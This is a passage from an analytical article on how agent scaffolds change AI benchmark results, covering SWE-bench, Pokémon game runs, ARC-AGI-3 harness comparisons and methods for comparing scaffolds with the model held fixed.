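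Even if a plateau were confirmed, the set of solved tasks could still be changing. In the invented example, the scores level off (30, 50, 60, 60), but the last step still changes the outcome of four of the ten tasks.

### SWE-bench from one-shot patches to a plain command line

Since 2023, researchers have tried scaffolds from every part of the scale on SWE-bench. The first score below is not directly comparable with the rest, which are all for the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The year is when each approach appeared, and some of the models came later.

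| Year | Approach | Stage | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One-shot patch from retrieved files | 1 | Claude 2 | 1.96% |
| 2024 | SWE-agent | 3 | GPT-4o | 23.2% |
| | | | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% |
| 2024 | Agentless, a fixed pipeline | 4 | GPT-4o | 38.8% |
| | | | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% |
| 2025 | Whole repository in the prompt | close to 1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0% |
| | | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8% |
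| 2025 | mini-SWE-agent | 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% |
| | | | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% |
| | | | GPT-5.5 | 82.6% |

The first tests on *SWE-bench* had no agent loop. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave each model the text of an issue and some files picked by a keyword search, and asked for a patch. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the 2,294 issues and GPT-4-turbo 1.31%. At one common prompt length, the search found none of the files that needed changing in almost half of the cases.

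But a perfect search would not have helped Claude 2 much. It resolved 4.8% of issues when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the real fix had changed, and 5.9% when they cut those files down to the changed lines and the lines around them.

These early results also include a real example similar to the invented tie, but between models. With the correct files supplied, Claude 2 solved 110 issues and SWE-Llama 13b, which the researchers had trained for the task, solved 91. Claude 2 solved only 42% of the issues that SWE-Llama solved, so the two had about 38 in common.

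*SWE-agent* (2024) gave models commands designed for searching a repository, viewing and editing files, and running tests, according to the overview of coding scaffolds in *SWE-MILE* (2026). It could belong to stage 3 or stage 4, because its commands suit most repository work but were designed for software engineering. A few months later, *Agentless* (2024) replaced the open loop with a fixed pipeline that locates the fault, writes a repair and validates the patch. The model cannot choose its own tools or plan its own steps.

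In the results that Guo and colleagues compiled, GPT-4o scored 15.6 points higher with the fixed pipeline than with SWE-agent. A plausible reason is that GPT-4o often chose its next step badly, whereas the pipeline's steps were set in advance.

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Putting It All into Context*, tested whether a model with a long enough context window needs to search the repository. They put as much of the repository as would fit into one prompt and asked for a patch, which turns an interactive task into a static one. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 38.0% this way, compared with 32.0% using a version of Agentless adapted to the model and 18.8% using CodeAct, the agent in OpenHands.

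The 38.0% result required more than one call. If a repository was too large, a separate call first ranked its files by relevance, and the researchers removed comments, documentation and tests to save space. The model then wrote eight patches, and a procedure borrowed from Agentless chose among them by running tests and taking a majority vote. On a random sample of 100 issues, a single patch without this selection succeeded 32% of the time, which is closer to a true stage 1 result. Avoiding a loop this way was also expensive, at about $2.60 per issue, compared with $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless.

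Jiang and colleagues found that scaffolds do not transfer well between models. Agentless was designed for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 11.0% with the unmodified version, because errors in parsing its replies built up from one step to the next. Anyone who tested only that version would have put many issues at stage 5 for Gemini, even though it could solve them from a single long prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with the open loop, scoring 58.0% with CodeAct and 48.6% when Gemini picked out six files and Claude wrote the patch from those alone.

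mini-SWE-agent brought back the loop with almost nothing around it. The approaches that researchers favoured had therefore moved up the scale from stage 1 to stage 4 and then most of the way back down. The scores put a minimum on how many issues moved with them. GPT-5.5 solved 413 of the 500 issues with mini-SWE-agent, and GPT-4o solved 194 with Agentless. At least 219 issues must therefore be solvable by GPT-5.5 with a minimal loop but not by GPT-4o with a specialised pipeline. Some of these successes may come from memory, since the issues and their fixes are public.

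The SWE-bench maintainers say they do not tune the mini-SWE-agent set-up behind their leaderboard for higher scores. Scores on the benchmark have little room left to rise. Claude Mythos led Steel.dev's tracker of SWE-bench Verified results with 93.9% in May 2026, and Vals AI lists the benchmark as archived. The same month, the SWE-bench team released ProgramBench, which tests whether models can write substantial software from scratch.

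### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

The history suggests that scaffolds matter less as models improve, and the spreads that Guo and colleagues report seem consistent with this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score ranges from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus's ranges only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

However, the Opus range mixes two models. The 73.2% is from Opus 4 with SWE-agent and added tools, and the other scores are from Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent (76.8%) and OpenHands (77.6%). Opus 4 scored 67.6% with mini-SWE-agent, so its spread is at least 5.6 points, while the two Opus 4.5 scores are less than a point apart. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet range may also mix versions. Its lowest score is dated June 2024, and according to a note on the data, other entries used an October 2024 version. Without the June result, the range is 49.0% to 53.6%.

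Comparing the same two scaffolds across several models is more informative:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with tools | Gain | Gain as a share of mini-SWE-agent's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 points | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 points | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 points | 17% |

The gain in points halves, mostly because the better models leave fewer failures to fix. The richer scaffold removes about a fifth of the failures each time. Reasoning settings may differ between these runs, which could explain the small decline in that share from 22% to 17%.

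### Pokémon with less and less help

Scaffolds have also become simpler in tests on Pokémon games, which take many thousands of actions to finish. Hobbyists and developers have run models on these games with very different amounts of help.

*Research Notes*, an account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red, describes these early models' difficulty seeing the screen as a serious bottleneck. The author was unwilling to spend about 50,000 steps and $1,500 on getting Claude through Mt. Moon, an early cave. One idea was to add a second copy of Claude that would receive a map and a goal and only give directions, which the author admitted was "a lot of spoon-feeding".

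Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue with a stage 4 scaffold. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* describes how the scaffold drew a grid over the screen, summarised the history about every 100 actions, and let the model call on specialised copies of itself. The run falls partly outside the scale because the developer sometimes stepped in, for example to limit the use of an escape item.

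Later runs used less scaffolding. According to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Anthropic says on its launch page for Claude Fable 5 that the model beat Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, "with a minimal, vision-only harness", but gives no step count, cost or code. The replication used a comparable scaffold to run Fable 5 on a Chinese translation of the game. The model won the first of eight gym badges after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and the run stopped at its 2,000-turn limit. This independently supports Anthropic's claim for the opening of the game but doesn't test the rest.

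If Anthropic's claim is right, finishing a Pokémon game is a stage 2 task for Fable 5. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the run on Pokémon Blue shows only that the task is at stage 4 or lower, and the two models played different games.

Even the length of a turn depends on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7 also finished a game, but *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* warns about its low step count. The scaffold let the model queue more button presses per turn than earlier versions could, so it may have pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to get equally far in fewer turns.

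Memorisation also complicates the comparison. *The Brave Wanderer* credits half of Fable 5's fluency in the FireRed test to walkthroughs the model had memorised. The model wrote down "Oak's Parcel", the name of an item, 141 turns before the game showed it. A walkthrough in the scaffold would count as specialised help, but a model that has memorised one doesn't need the scaffold to supply it. The author therefore switched to a fan-made Pokémon game released in January 2026, which the model was less likely to know.

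### How scaffold ideas end up inside models

Outside help can end up inside a model through memorised walkthroughs. Developers also train models to use methods that began as scaffolding. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Google researchers first added it as a scaffold around GPT-3. OpenAI then developed the idea internally and built it into o1, a model it released in 2024. The paper predicts that other general ideas will also move from independent research to developers' own scaffolds and then into their models.

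Jiang and colleagues found that removing the chain-of-thought instructions from their prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro cut its success rate on the sample of 100 issues from 32% to 9%. Those instructions count as part of the scaffold here, but models like o1 have the same kind of reasoning built in. A task that needs a carefully written prompt with one model can therefore need only a plain single call with another.

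Guo and colleagues describe the same process for planning, tool use, checking and error recovery, which developers increasingly build into models by training them in interactive environments. A scaffold that prompts the model to run the tests before stopping becomes unnecessary once the model reliably does so without the prompt.

Absorption makes stage 1 harder to define. A tester may send one request and receive one answer, but *ARC-AGI-3* notes that the model could be using tools behind the developer's interface, where outsiders can't see them. A "single call" may then contain a whole agent loop. The practical solution is to define the stage by what the tester's software does and to record whether the developer's service can run tools.

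Training can also tie a model to particular scaffolds. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, gives GPT models one format for editing files and other models a different one. A minimal loop that uses one format for every model may suit some models' training better than others', so a task's stage can depend partly on that fit.

However good a model is, it can't replace its whole scaffold, because software outside it has to execute its commands and run the tests. Barbaste and colleagues argue that commercial coding agents keep growing because users need safety, reliability and integration with their work, not because models need the extra code to complete tasks.

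### When more scaffolding loses tasks

A task that is solvable at stage 2 is not always solvable at stages 3 and 4, so a tester can't start with the richest scaffold and treat everything it solves as the model's full range. The invented example shows this, and so do real results. In the comparison by Kumar and colleagues, the ReAct loop did worse than a single call on the penguin puzzles. Barbaste and colleagues report that within Agentic Harness Engineering, the evolved tools and long-term memory raised the score by 3.3 and 5.6 points respectively, while the evolved system prompt on its own lowered it by 2.3.

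These scaffolds differ in many ways at once. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, in which each version of a scaffold contains everything in the version before it. It takes tasks from two existing benchmarks, EnterpriseOps-Gym (office workflows) and Agents' Last Exam (a varied set of computer tasks), and adds capabilities in three to six steps, starting with the most widely used. The capabilities are tools, written procedures called skills, or specialist agents to which a lead agent can delegate. Each task is first run at the step where everything it requires is available, then again at every later step. The model and the task stay the same and nothing carries over between steps, so only the number of options grows.

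The table below shows the share of tasks that GPT-5 passed with only the capabilities listed as necessary for each task, and with the full collection. The last column shows the largest drop in performance on earlier tasks as the collection grew, relative to earlier performance.

| What grew | EnterpriseOps-Gym: necessary only / full | Agents' Last Exam: necessary only / full | Largest relative loss on earlier tasks |
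|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 26.0% / 30.2% | 11.6% / 12.2% | 5.3% |
| Skills | 18.9% / 18.9% | 7.4% / 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Specialist agents | 6.5% / 8.8% | 5.3% / 4.2% | 34.7% |

Adding tools raised the average on both benchmarks, but performance on tasks from earlier steps fell as the tool collection grew. Ke and colleagues call this decline harness-induced forgetting. An overview figure in the paper shows larger drops, of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

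The 34.7% loss comes from Agents' Last Exam, where the lead agent passed about 4% of 63 tasks, or fewer than three, so the loss could amount to a single task. It is also the worst of several results, which makes it more likely to be partly due to chance. The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size.

Delegation records suggest how an agent can get worse when more help is available. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the researchers enlarged the pool of specialists and compared the tasks the lead agent still solved with those it no longer solved. Its choice of specialists had changed more on the lost tasks (25%) than on those it still solved (13%). The change came mostly from no longer calling some of the specialists that had been part of its earlier successes, not from sending work to irrelevant new ones.

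Skills had little effect because GPT-5 used almost none of them. In tests where each task came with only its relevant skills, Codex with GPT-5.5 used 82% of them and Claude Code used 15%. If a model doesn't use a scaffold's skill library, the scaffold is in practice the same as one without the library, whatever stage its design suggests.

On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the full collection of tools scored four points higher than the hand-picked set but used nearly three times as many tokens, even though the hand-picked set contained every tool listed as necessary. A model with only the necessary tools can in principle solve a task, but it may succeed more often with extra ones, perhaps because they let it check its work or take another route. Finding the least scaffold that solves a task therefore requires running the model, because a list of what the task requires is not enough to determine it.

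Because solved sets are not nested, a task's stage number does not show which other scaffolds solve it. In the invented example, tasks 1 and 3 are both at stage 1, but the general-purpose scaffold solves task 1 and fails task 3. A company using that scaffold would therefore fail a task ranked among the easiest. Recording the result for every scaffold, as well as the lowest stage that succeeds, would show this.

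## A worked case: ARC-AGI-3 under different scaffolds

Many groups have run ARC-AGI-3 with their own scaffolds, sometimes using the same model on the same games, so its results show a scaffold's effect more directly than most. The two earlier versions of the benchmark, released in 2019 and March 2025, used static grid puzzles in which the player infers a rule from a few examples.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are turn-based and come without instructions. Each one shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and accepts some combination of five keys, an undo key and clicks on a cell. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and players must combine what they learned in earlier levels to solve later ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished the first time they played.

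The benchmark has 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and reserves another 55 for a competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. Scores on different sets aren't comparable. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly more difficult than the public ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit the paper better, since it scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set with the same scaffold.

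### Why the score is not a success rate

The score depends on how many actions the model takes as well as how many levels it finishes. If the human baseline for level l is h_l actions and the agent takes a_l, the level score is

S_l = min(1.15, h_l / a_l)².

The baseline is the action count of a middle-ranked person among those who finished the level, for example the third of five. Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the agent finishes the first k, level l has weight l and the game score is

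E = min( Σ_{l≤k} l / Σ_{l≤n} l , Σ_{l≤k} l·S_l / Σ_{l≤n} l ).

The first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores (1/2)², or 25%, on a level. Suppose an agent finishes all five levels of a game at that rate because it keeps repeating experiments it has forgotten. A scaffold that reduced its actions to 1.25 times the baseline would raise its score to 64%, even though the agent would solve no additional levels. Another agent that matched the baseline on the first four levels but never finished the fifth would score almost the same, 67%.

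Low scores are just as ambiguous. An agent scores 6.7% if it finishes only the first of five levels at human pace, or if it finishes all five using 3.9 times as many actions as a human. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. At that point, finishing the level would earn only 4% of its full credit.

Scores near 100% are easier to interpret. Missing the last level of one five-level game lowers that game's score by a third and the average over 55 games by 0.6 points. A semi-private score of 99.9% is therefore possible only if every level was finished.

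### What the Duke result shows about transfer

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. Every model received the same minimal prompt and no tools. On the semi-private set, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%.

Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds aimed at three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then ran the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built one that lets the model run Python code to retrieve what it needs from the record of its past moves without rereading everything. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this scaffold and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both ways.

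TR87 is not one of the three target games, so both games were new to the scaffold's builders. The results therefore show that the scaffold transferred to one unseen game but not to the other. *ARC-AGI-3* instead treats them as evidence that gains from engineered scaffolds don't carry over from seen games to unseen ones, and The Decoder likewise reported that the model did well on a "known" game and failed on an unfamiliar one. The results do support the paper's other conclusion, that neither the display nor the way of entering moves prevented Opus 4.6 from playing, at least on TR87.

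The Duke team's overall result suggests that TR87 was not an isolated success. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most scores are self-reported, lists the team's agent at 50.2% on the public set, dated 13 March 2026. Even if the agent scored 100% on all three target games, it must have averaged at least 43% on the other 22. This assumes the listed agent is essentially the one ARC Prize tested.

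Later competition results also show transfer to hidden games. In June, a team called Tufa Labs won a mid-competition prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, an approach ARC Prize likens to the Duke scaffold. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same team won the final ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model ran inside the software behind Codex, on a single graphics card without internet access. Each agent tested its guesses with short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files.

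The competitors designed these systems for ARC-AGI-3, and Frieder also changed the model's weights through training, so the scores are weak evidence of what unmodified models can do. The scores also don't resolve the larger concern in the paper, that such methods might not help outside the benchmark. But within the benchmark, a method developed on some games can clearly work on others.

### Discarded reasoning and deleted history

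Scores with the common scaffold stayed very low through the spring. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize studied 160 recorded games and reasoning traces and attributed the failures to the models.

It found that the models often noticed what an action did without working out the rule behind it, and mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew. In one game, GPT-5.5 recognised that movement was mirrored but kept returning to other theories, including that the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong. A model could also finish a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It then applied a version of this theory to the second level and never recovered.

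By the end of June, the best semi-private score was only 1.5%, from Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.8% in July. OpenAI did not understand why a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at puzzle games, so it looked for causes in the scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, identifies two causes.

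OpenAI's models write private reasoning before their visible reply. ChatGPT and Codex keep this reasoning in the conversation, but the scaffold discarded it after every action. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the short notes that accompanied them, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Nearly all of that text is game grids, and one grid has 4,096 cells, so the limit leaves room for about 42 grids. People take about 50 actions to finish one level of vc33. An agent that needed as many actions as a person could therefore lose its record of how the level began before finishing it.

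OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning retained and with compaction instead of deletion. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. With its earlier reasoning available, the model thought for less time before each move and followed more coherent strategies. OpenAI does not report a score for each change separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain.

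This makes the diagnosis from May less certain. A model may keep reopening a settled question because it reasons badly or because its scaffold has discarded the reasoning that settled it, and the replay looks the same in both cases. OpenAI reran only GPT-5.6 Sol, so its experiment cannot show how much of GPT-5.5's confusion came from discarded reasoning.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's 38.3% with the record of 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had set on 24 July. The comparison is misleading because Opus 5's score is for the semi-private set with the common scaffold, while GPT-5.6 Sol's is for the public set with OpenAI's own scaffold. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), ARC Prize also tested Opus 5 only at high reasoning effort because the testing window was short, whereas OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort.

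### Near-perfect scores on the public games

GPT-5.6 Sol scored far lower with retention and compaction than it did with a more specialised scaffold. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a scaffold called Schema, which has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against the record of play, and plan moves inside the program before making them. The scores below are all for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games.

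| Scaffold | What it adds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's common scaffold | Nothing beyond the basic loop | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's version | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | A procedure for modelling each game as a program | 95.4% |

The researchers ran Schema on every game at the second-highest reasoning effort, used the highest to rerun any that scored below 80, and kept the better result. Keeping the better of two attempts inflates the score, but probably doesn't explain most of the 57-point difference. Schema scored 99% with Opus 4.8 for the first runs and Fable 5 for the reruns.

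Several other groups have reported similar scores, often cheaply. On the community leaderboard, an agent called baseline1 scored 99.0% for $400 and one called Retrodict scored 99.9% for $654. Like Schema, both check their theories of a game against what has already happened. A more elaborate scaffold does not guarantee a high score. DreamTeam, a system of six cooperating agents, cost $18,000 and scored 38.1%. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, and gave it memory and the ability to run code, but it scored only 5.2%. The leaderboard does not list the model behind each entry, so some of these differences may come from the models.

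Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a near-perfect score with Opus 5 and contrasts it with the model's 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The Strands agent played 25 games, which is the size of the public set, while the leaderboard score comes from the 55 semi-private games, so the difference between the two scores can't measure the real improvement. That improvement is probably large, since GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the two sets were only 5.5 points apart with the same scaffold.

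Strands calls its scaffold minimal, meaning that it uses a standard agent loop and basic tools, but it gives the model much more to work with than ARC Prize's does. It saves the whole history of a game to a file that the model can search with shell commands, and it lets the model write and run its own programs. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games.

NVIDIA makes a similar comparison for its AVO agent system, which it says raised Opus 5's score from a 30% baseline to 100%. The baseline matches the model's score on the semi-private games, but the 100% is probably from the public games, because ARC Prize does not release the others.

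### GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set

In early September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same semi-private games under two scaffolds, so only the scaffold differed. In the Standard harness, the common scaffold, the model decides what to write down for later turns. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize reworded this harness's prompt around the time of the Opus 4.8 test to invite the model more openly to carry notes forward. For Astra, the Provider Adapter harness adds retained reasoning and compaction, the two settings OpenAI had recommended in July.

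| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

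Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Varying the reasoning effort changed its score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but only three with the adapter. A plausible explanation is that a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to reconstruct the game every time, and more effort helps it do so. A model that keeps its earlier reasoning has much less to reconstruct.

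Oddly, Astra scored twice as high on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Without private reasoning, it may have written more of its thinking in the visible reply, where the Standard harness could carry its notes forward. Chance could also play a part, because ARC Prize reports only one run per condition. For the same reason, small differences between the adapter scores mean little. The 1.3-point difference between maximum and high effort is equivalent to missing the last level in about two five-level games.

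The adapter was cheaper than the Standard harness at every effort level. With either harness, runs at maximum effort cost the least, probably because an agent that understands a game sooner needs fewer turns. All twelve runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. If ARC Prize had enforced the limit, many games might have ended early and counted as failures, particularly with the Standard harness.

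The score rewards efficiency, so the 37-point gap between the best results does not by itself show that the adapter enabled Astra to finish more games. ARC Prize's count of solved games is better evidence. It found 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, across the public and semi-private games and all six effort settings. The adapter's scores are so high that Astra must have finished more than 300 of the 330 combinations in the semi-private set alone. If "solved" means finishing every level of a game, the adapter let Astra solve well over 100 combinations that it failed with the Standard harness. On the 167 combinations that it solved with both, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

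With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. The score gives no extra credit beyond 1.15 times human efficiency, so most of this advantage does not affect it.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% figure in its opening summary. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that news reports widely compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, 55 points more than Sol, and switching Astra to the adapter added another 37 points.

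Constantin's headline therefore understates the model's contribution. Even the last 37 points depend on the model, because the adapter contains no strategies or facts about the games and preserves only the model's own observations, actions and conclusions. Schema, by contrast, supplies a method for solving the games.

### Two conditions on one leaderboard

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it gives the model all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to remember. The foundation believes a future general intelligence should succeed under these conditions. The interface is also the same for every model. With the adapter, each developer decides how to compress the history, and outsiders cannot read the retained reasoning. A high score with the adapter could therefore partly reflect better engineering of the developer's service.

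OpenAI argues that its models learn to work with retained reasoning and compaction during training and have both when customers use them. Removing these features tests the model in a situation it was not built for and that few users will encounter. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's position, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize notes that the testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, which is a good reason to exclude scaffolds like Schema from the comparison.

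François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he ruled out scaffolds that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that are available to every customer of a developer's service. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but thought it tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and costs. This standard allows the adapter but rules out Schema. Strands is harder to classify because it combines a general toolkit with code written for these games.

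ARC Prize decided to publish both scores because they measure different things. The adapter score is better evidence of whether Astra can learn and win these games. The Standard score shows how well Astra does when it has to keep its own notes, which matters to anyone running it in software that discards its reasoning.

Results for later models show what a reader would miss by seeing only one of the two scores. The Standard scores for the three newer models below come from Faisal, and the other scores come from ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the harness. That score was presumably obtained with the adapter, since Faisal gives a Standard score of 81.2%.

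| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

With the adapter, all four models score within three points of each other, so the benchmark barely distinguishes them. With the Standard harness, their scores span 31 points, and Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points instead of trailing it by two.

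The summary list in *Results* has only one ARC-AGI-3 column and does not label the harness, so GPT-5.6's 7.78% from July and GPT-6's 99.95% from September look as if they came from the same test. Anyone using the list to track progress needs to look up the harness behind each number first.

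## Comparing scaffolds with the model held fixed

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the same games with different scaffolds. Other comparisons that hold the model fixed have produced conflicting results. Claude Opus 4.5 nearly doubled its score on one benchmark when researchers moved it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, but in a different test Claude Code gave it no measurable advantage. The results conflict partly because of how researchers set up the comparisons.

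### How to set up the comparison

For a model M, the effect of replacing scaffold S₁ with S₂ is the average change in its chance of success over n tasks:

Δ = (1/n) Σ_t [ p(t, M, S₂, E) − p(t, M, S₁, E) ].

The tasks, model, environment and grader have to be the same in both terms, or Δ will also include the effects of any differences. This includes the model's reasoning effort and the limits on memory and time, which can change a score by several points on their own.

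An evaluator testing whether compaction helps should give both scaffolds identical tools, but one choosing between two finished products would do better to keep each product's own tools, because the customer will be using them. Equal token budgets can still favour one scaffold. For example, a scaffold that has several copies of the model propose and rate each action reaches the limit sooner than a plain loop does. Running both scaffolds at more than one limit shows whether the limit decides the result.

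Both scaffolds should attempt the same tasks, so that the evaluator can compare them task by task. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran the open model Qwen3.6 on 169 issues from SWE-bench Verified, using a plain and a modified configuration of one scaffold. Both configurations solved 38 issues and neither solved 92. Only the modified one solved another 34, and only the plain one solved the remaining 5. The comparison depends only on these last 39 issues. If the modification made no difference, either configuration would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of them, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments.

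The gain is (34 − 5)/169, or 17.2 points. If b and c are the two one-sided counts, its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which gives a 95% interval of about 17 ± 7 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different sets of issues would widen the interval to ±10.

Pairing does not remove the luck in individual runs. Only repetition reduces it, and Lewis ran each issue once per configuration. If a model solves a task half the time, two runs will give different results half the time, even with identical scaffolds.

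To find out which part of a scaffold matters, an evaluator has to change one part at a time. Lewis's modification combined three changes, so the 17 points are their combined effect. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, gives an upper bound on the effect of a single component. If the component operates in a share p of runs, removing it cannot change the success rate by more than p, provided both versions face the same random choices. For example, a loop detector that fires in 3% of runs can explain at most three percentage points of a gap.

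Both scaffolds also have to work on the test machines. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared three scaffolds, two of which would not install on some of the benchmark's machine images. The researchers repaired the images before testing. Otherwise, the installation failures could have been mistaken for weaknesses of the agents.

### Reading scaffold effects off a leaderboard

Nobody controls these conditions on an open leaderboard, where teams decide which model to use, how long to tune a scaffold for it and which result to submit. The full SWE-bench Verified leaderboard includes everything from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them.

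*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) used published results to estimate how much scores vary when the model stays the same. Of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, 61 named a single identifiable model. These covered 30 models and 34 scaffolds, but only 55 of the 1,020 possible model-scaffold pairs.

Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 issues, a range of 29.8 points. Teams had submitted five model-scaffold pairs more than once, and the median range among those repeats was 5.4 points, a rough measure of how much scores vary when the model and scaffold stay the same.

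The first median is 2.9 times the second, but this ratio probably overstates the effect of scaffolds, because a range tends to widen as it covers more results. Nine scores that differed only by chance would have a range about 2.6 times as wide, on average, as two such scores. The repeats don't measure chance alone, either. Three submissions that paired EPAM's scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 issues, and these results probably differ because EPAM changed the scaffold between submissions.

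Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula that adds a scaffold effect to a model effect. The estimated scaffold effects span 37.6 points and the model effects 47.9. The formula accounts for 98.9% of the variation, but a close fit is unsurprising because it has 16 adjustable numbers and only 20 scores to fit. The researchers describe all these results as associations, because a team that puts more work into its scaffold may also tune it to a particular model. Teams also have little reason to submit a combination that did badly, so the leaderboard may understate how poorly a model can perform in an unsuitable scaffold.

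### Gaps of 30 points and more

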